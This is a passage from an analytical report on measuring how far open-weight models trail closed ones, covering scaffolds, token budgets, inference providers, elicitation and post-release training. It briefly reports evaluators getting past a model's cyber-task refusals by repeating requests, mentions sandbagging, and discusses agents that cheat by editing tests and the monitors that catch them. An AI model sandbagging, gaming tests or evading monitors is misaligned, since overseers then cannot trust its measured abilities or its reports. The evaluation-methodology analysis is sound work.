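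*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. To apply this to the lag, an evaluator could run the open model and closed models of similar ability in two or three scaffolds, then calculate the lag once with all the models in the same scaffold and once with each model's best result. The same-scaffold lag better measures the models themselves.

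Defenders have more reason to care about each model's best result across scaffolds, since an attacker can choose whichever scaffold works. That result can improve after release, because a scaffold written months later can be used with weights that people have already downloaded. An open model may therefore reach a closed model's level without new training. The new scaffold might also help closed models, but defenders would still lose the protection they had while no open model could do the same work.

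## Token budgets, inference providers and effort

After choosing a scaffold, an evaluator must decide how many tokens each run may use, whose servers will run the open-weight model, and how long to spend preparing that model for the tests. Like the scaffold, these choices change the measured lag only if they affect open and closed models differently.

### Token budgets

In June 2025, METR allowed R1 and R1-0528 up to 8 million tokens per run and the other four DeepSeek and Qwen models up to 2 million. R1 produces long chains of thought, so a budget that is ample for V3 could cut R1 off mid-task.

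To check whether the budgets were large enough, METR plotted each model's time horizon against the number of tokens used. For each hypothetical cap, it counted the runs that had succeeded by that point, treated unfinished runs as failures and recalculated the horizon. For example, an agent that succeeds in four of its eight runs, after 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6 million tokens, has two successes at a cap of 0.5 million, three at 1 million and four at 2 million. If the curve flattens well before the real cap, more tokens would probably add little. If it is still rising at the cap, the budget limited the model's measured horizon.

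METR expected only Qwen2.5-72B to gain much from a larger token budget, but the service running that model was too unreliable for longer runs. Even a small gain could have mattered, since a time horizon only seconds longer would have made the first match earlier. METR's curves give little reason to think the token budget lengthened the lag for the DeepSeek models.

The best evidence on newer models comes from AISI's July 2026 study of cyber tasks. AISI repeated the short-task comparison on a larger set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million per attempt. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models, so their lags in months did not change, although the score gaps may have changed somewhat.

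On AISI's long exercise, The Last Ones, a larger token budget made GLM-5.2 look further behind closed models. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, but it stalled at step 11. If AISI had stopped the runs before that stall, GLM-5.2 would have matched Claude Opus 4.6, and the estimated lag would have been 4.3 months instead of the 6.7 months found with the full budget. This is one model on one exercise, but it suggests that a small budget can hide a closed model's advantage on long tasks.

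A token cap can also affect the doubling time used to convert score gaps into months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% cyber time horizon of frontier models was doubling every 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. If the newest closed models benefit most from larger budgets, the horizon would double faster under a higher limit.

### Equal tokens or equal money

Some open models use unusually many tokens to get their scores. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking used more tokens on the Intelligence Index than any model before it, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The commentator thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that all of Kimi K3's published benchmarks used maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol used on similar tests. With equal token budgets, Kimi K3 would probably look further behind. thezvi estimates that it trails the closed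 frontier by at least four months, with a best guess of six, while Raschka calculated 3.1 months from a general index.

Comparing models at equal cost favors open models. AISI compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28.

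A user could spend the savings on repeated attempts. From METR's TH1 data, louismegatron, in *louismegatron's shortform*, estimated that Chinese models could match the leading American ones by running each task twice, and still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

r = 1 − (1 − p)^n

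Applying this formula to R1-0528's fitted curve gives a two-attempt horizon of about 2 hours, longer than o3's single-attempt horizon of 92 minutes.

But attempts at the same task are far from independent. GPT-5 succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for only about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and a second attempt can help only with those. It would raise GPT-5's overall success rate from 50% to at most 58%, while the formula predicts 75%. If R1-0528's results followed the same pattern, a second attempt would extend its horizon from 31 minutes to roughly 52. With a doubling time of 4 months, that gain equals about 3 months of progress, or half of R1-0528's measured lag behind o3.

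Someone also has to identify which attempt succeeded. This is easy if the task comes with reliable tests, and much harder if the result needs an expert's judgment. Closed models can retry too, so retries close the gap only for users limited by money.

### Inference providers

METR needs a provider that keeps no data, so it ran Kimi K2 Thinking through Novita AI. Moonshot's own service would have been the natural reference for the model's performance, but Epoch AI points out that developers' services often have weaker data guarantees than outside providers. *How far behind are open models?* reports that Epoch AI, for FrontierMath, and WeirdML's researchers also use outside providers. Closed models usually run on servers their developers control or approve, so faulty serving is more likely to make the lag look longer than shorter.

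Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* checks how well other companies run its models. It sends about 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. "Trigger similarity" measures how well the two agree on when to call a tool, such as a command line. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of the provider's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider reproduced. "Valid calls" is the share of tool calls in the correct format. The results below are for Kimi K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025, four days before METR published the model's time horizon.

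| Provider or serving software | Trigger similarity | Tool calls | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,958 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 73% | 1,703 | 100% |
| **Novita AI** | 72.2% | 1,778 | 96.5% |
| vLLM | At least 73% | 2,128 | 87.2% |
| Together | At least 73% | 1,893 | 84.6% |
| Chutes | 68.1% | 3,657 | 83.0% |

Novita narrowly missed the 73% that Moonshot considers acceptable. The shortfall is smaller than it looks, because the model's responses vary from run to run and Moonshot's own service averaged only 76% in Moonshot's repeated tests. Novita produced valid calls more often than many providers, but 3.5% of its calls were malformed. If calls failed independently at that rate, more than four in five runs with 50 calls would contain at least one malformed call. A good scaffold can report the error and let the agent try again, so a malformed call may waste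 only one step.

These results don't show how Novita performed in METR's runs. Moonshot reached Novita through OpenRouter, an intermediary that can add its own faults. Moonshot also sells access to its models, so it benefits if rival providers look unreliable. However, Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) cites an independent evaluation by Andon Labs that also found much better tool calling on Moonshot's service.

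Only a large fault would change Kimi's first-match lag. Kimi's horizon was 58 minutes, and it would have had to exceed o3's 94 minutes for the first match to become Grok 4, which would have cut the lag from 6.7 months to 3.9. The converted score gap is more sensitive to faults. With a doubling time of 4 months, a fault that shortened Kimi's horizon by a tenth would add 0.6 months to the gap, and one that shortened it by a third would add 2.3.

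Epoch AI found that scores depended on the provider for every open model it tested, even on GPQA-Diamond, which requires no tools. It ran five models, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, and averaged four runs per provider. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers. Others rejected requests because of rate limits or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning setting for gpt-oss through OpenRouter, so low, medium and high effort performed the same.

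In this experiment, Epoch AI allowed three retries and then counted service errors as wrong answers. It normally tries to remove such errors before publishing a score, so the experiment overstates the damage to a careful evaluator's results. But a subtly faulty model is harder to notice than a rejected request.

Providers ran the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. Similarly, in Moonshot's checks, the provider Novita passed with the older Kimi K2 0905 and produced no malformed calls, but fell short with K2 Thinking, which was nine days old. Evaluators who test an open model soon after release are therefore more likely to overstate how far it trails closed models.

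Many of these faults have ordinary, fixable causes. Willison reports Artificial Analysis results for gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition, in which several providers scored 93.3% and Microsoft's Azure scored 80%. Azure had been running an old version of the vLLM serving software and later updated it. The lowest score, 36.7%, came from a provider that sells compressed versions of models.

Scores can still depend on the hardware and software when evaluators run the weights themselves. Durner found that gpt-oss-20b's scores on security tests sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more between two combinations of hardware and software. Kimi K2 also depends on its chat template, the file that arranges messages and tool descriptions into text for the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using copies of the model with a later version of that template. Moonshot's own service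 also repairs the labels on earlier tool calls before the model reads them, and other providers had to add this step.

To catch such faults, evaluators often try to reproduce a developer's published score, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond. That check is reassuring, but agents read and write much more text than a science question requires. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a later set of checks that includes long mathematical answers, because short benchmarks can fail to reveal memory errors and damage from compression. It also includes a full agentic coding test on SWE-bench.

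Epoch AI's index reduces the problem by taking each model's highest score on a benchmark across providers and effort settings. A low score from a bad provider then doesn't affect the index if there is also a result from a good one. But the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, which favors the models that evaluators test most often.

The request format can also affect scores. Many evaluators use a standard interface modeled on OpenAI's because almost every provider supports it. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports that scores on tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service, differ by 23 percentage points between that interface and its own. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. The tests differ and the figures come from the developers themselves, but they show how a shared interface could hold back one model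 much more than another.

### Time spent on elicitation

METR spent about one workday preparing each DeepSeek or Qwen model, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It does this work on development tasks, which it keeps separate from the test tasks. If METR tuned its setup on the test tasks, it would tend to keep changes that happened to suit those tasks, and would overestimate the model's time horizon.

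The separate sets don't correct for unequal effort. If an extra week of work on a closed model lengthened its horizon by half, the open model's lag would grow by 2.3 months at a doubling time of 4 months. Unequal effort probably made the DeepSeek models look somewhat further behind, but the size of the effect is unknown because METR has not published horizons from before and after extra work on an open model.

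Temperature settings might also affect results. METR ran V3 and V3-0324 at a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next token almost every time, and ran both R1 models at 0.6. A higher temperature might have helped V3, because a low temperature can encourage repetition and V3 had often failed METR's first evaluation by trying the same action repeatedly. However, when Epoch AI varied gpt-oss's prompts and temperature on GPQA-Diamond, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, with no statistically significant differences.

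AISI did no special elicitation for open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused short cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Counting those refusals as failures would have understated the model's ability and overstated the lag.

A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR warned that its 2025 setup would not reliably detect this in either open or closed models.

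### Runs that cheat

How evaluators handle cheating can change a model's time horizon, because an agent that edits the tests may appear to have solved a task far beyond its ability. METR's June 2025 monitor rated transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating and was told to score lower when unsure. This reduces false accusations but may let some cheating through. METR now uses language models, keywords and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before METR changes any scores.

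Scoring cheating runs as zero barely changed the results for the DeepSeek and Qwen models, but it can have a larger effect on a model that cheats successfully. For example, if a tenth of a closed model's successes at every task length came from cheating, and its success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, scoring those runs as zero would shorten its horizon by a little over a fifth. At a doubling time of 4 months, that would cut an open model's lag by about 1.5 months.

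Scoring a run as zero for cheating can also understate an agent's ability, since the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. An evaluator could instead block the exploit and run the task again. Evaluators need to use the same method for both the open and closed models, or the measured lag will partly reflect how carefully they looked for cheating in each.

### Training after release

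A new scaffold leaves an open model's weights unchanged, but anyone with enough computing power can train them further. A release-day score may therefore understate what later versions can do.

METR tested four DeepSeek models, V3, R1, V3-0324 and R1-0528, which share a base model but differ in their later training. All four ran in the same scaffold on the same software tasks, although the R1 models had larger token budgets. The horizon rose 69%, from 18.5 minutes for V3 in December 2024 to 31.2 minutes for R1-0528 five months later.

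With a doubling time of 4 months, that gain equals 3.0 months of progress. V3 was 4.3 months behind o1 by score gap when it came out. With R1-0528's horizon, the same base model would have been only 1.3 months behind. But o3 was out by the time R1-0528 was released, so although later training had improved the base model a lot, the gap to the closed frontier had grown to 6.3 months. The 3-month figure is rough because the errors on the individual horizons are large.

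DeepSeek did that training itself, and few outsiders have comparable resources. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did retrain an open model. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released in January. Willison quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor used continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training" (reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward). The statement included no scores from before and after the training. An outside company can therefore retrain an open model this way within three months of its release, but this case doesn't show how much of the lag such training can remove.

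CAISI measured 74% on SWE-bench Verified for the version of DeepSeek V4 Pro released in April 2026, and Vals AI measured 96.4% for the August version. CAISI and Vals AI used different scaffolds and budgets, so it is unclear how much of the 22-point difference came from further training.

Closed models also improve after release. The horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew by 59% in the four months between its June and October 2024 versions. DeepSeek's grew by 69% in five months, a slightly slower rate. METR and other evaluators treat such updates as new models, so a lag measured between the latest versions includes the effect of post-release training on both open and closed models.

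A defender who wants to know when an open model will match a particular closed model needs a different comparison, because anyone with the resources can keep improving the open weights while the closed model's measured score stays fixed. If DeepSeek's 2025 gain is typical, an open base model that is three months behind a closed model at release could match it about five months later, without a new base model.
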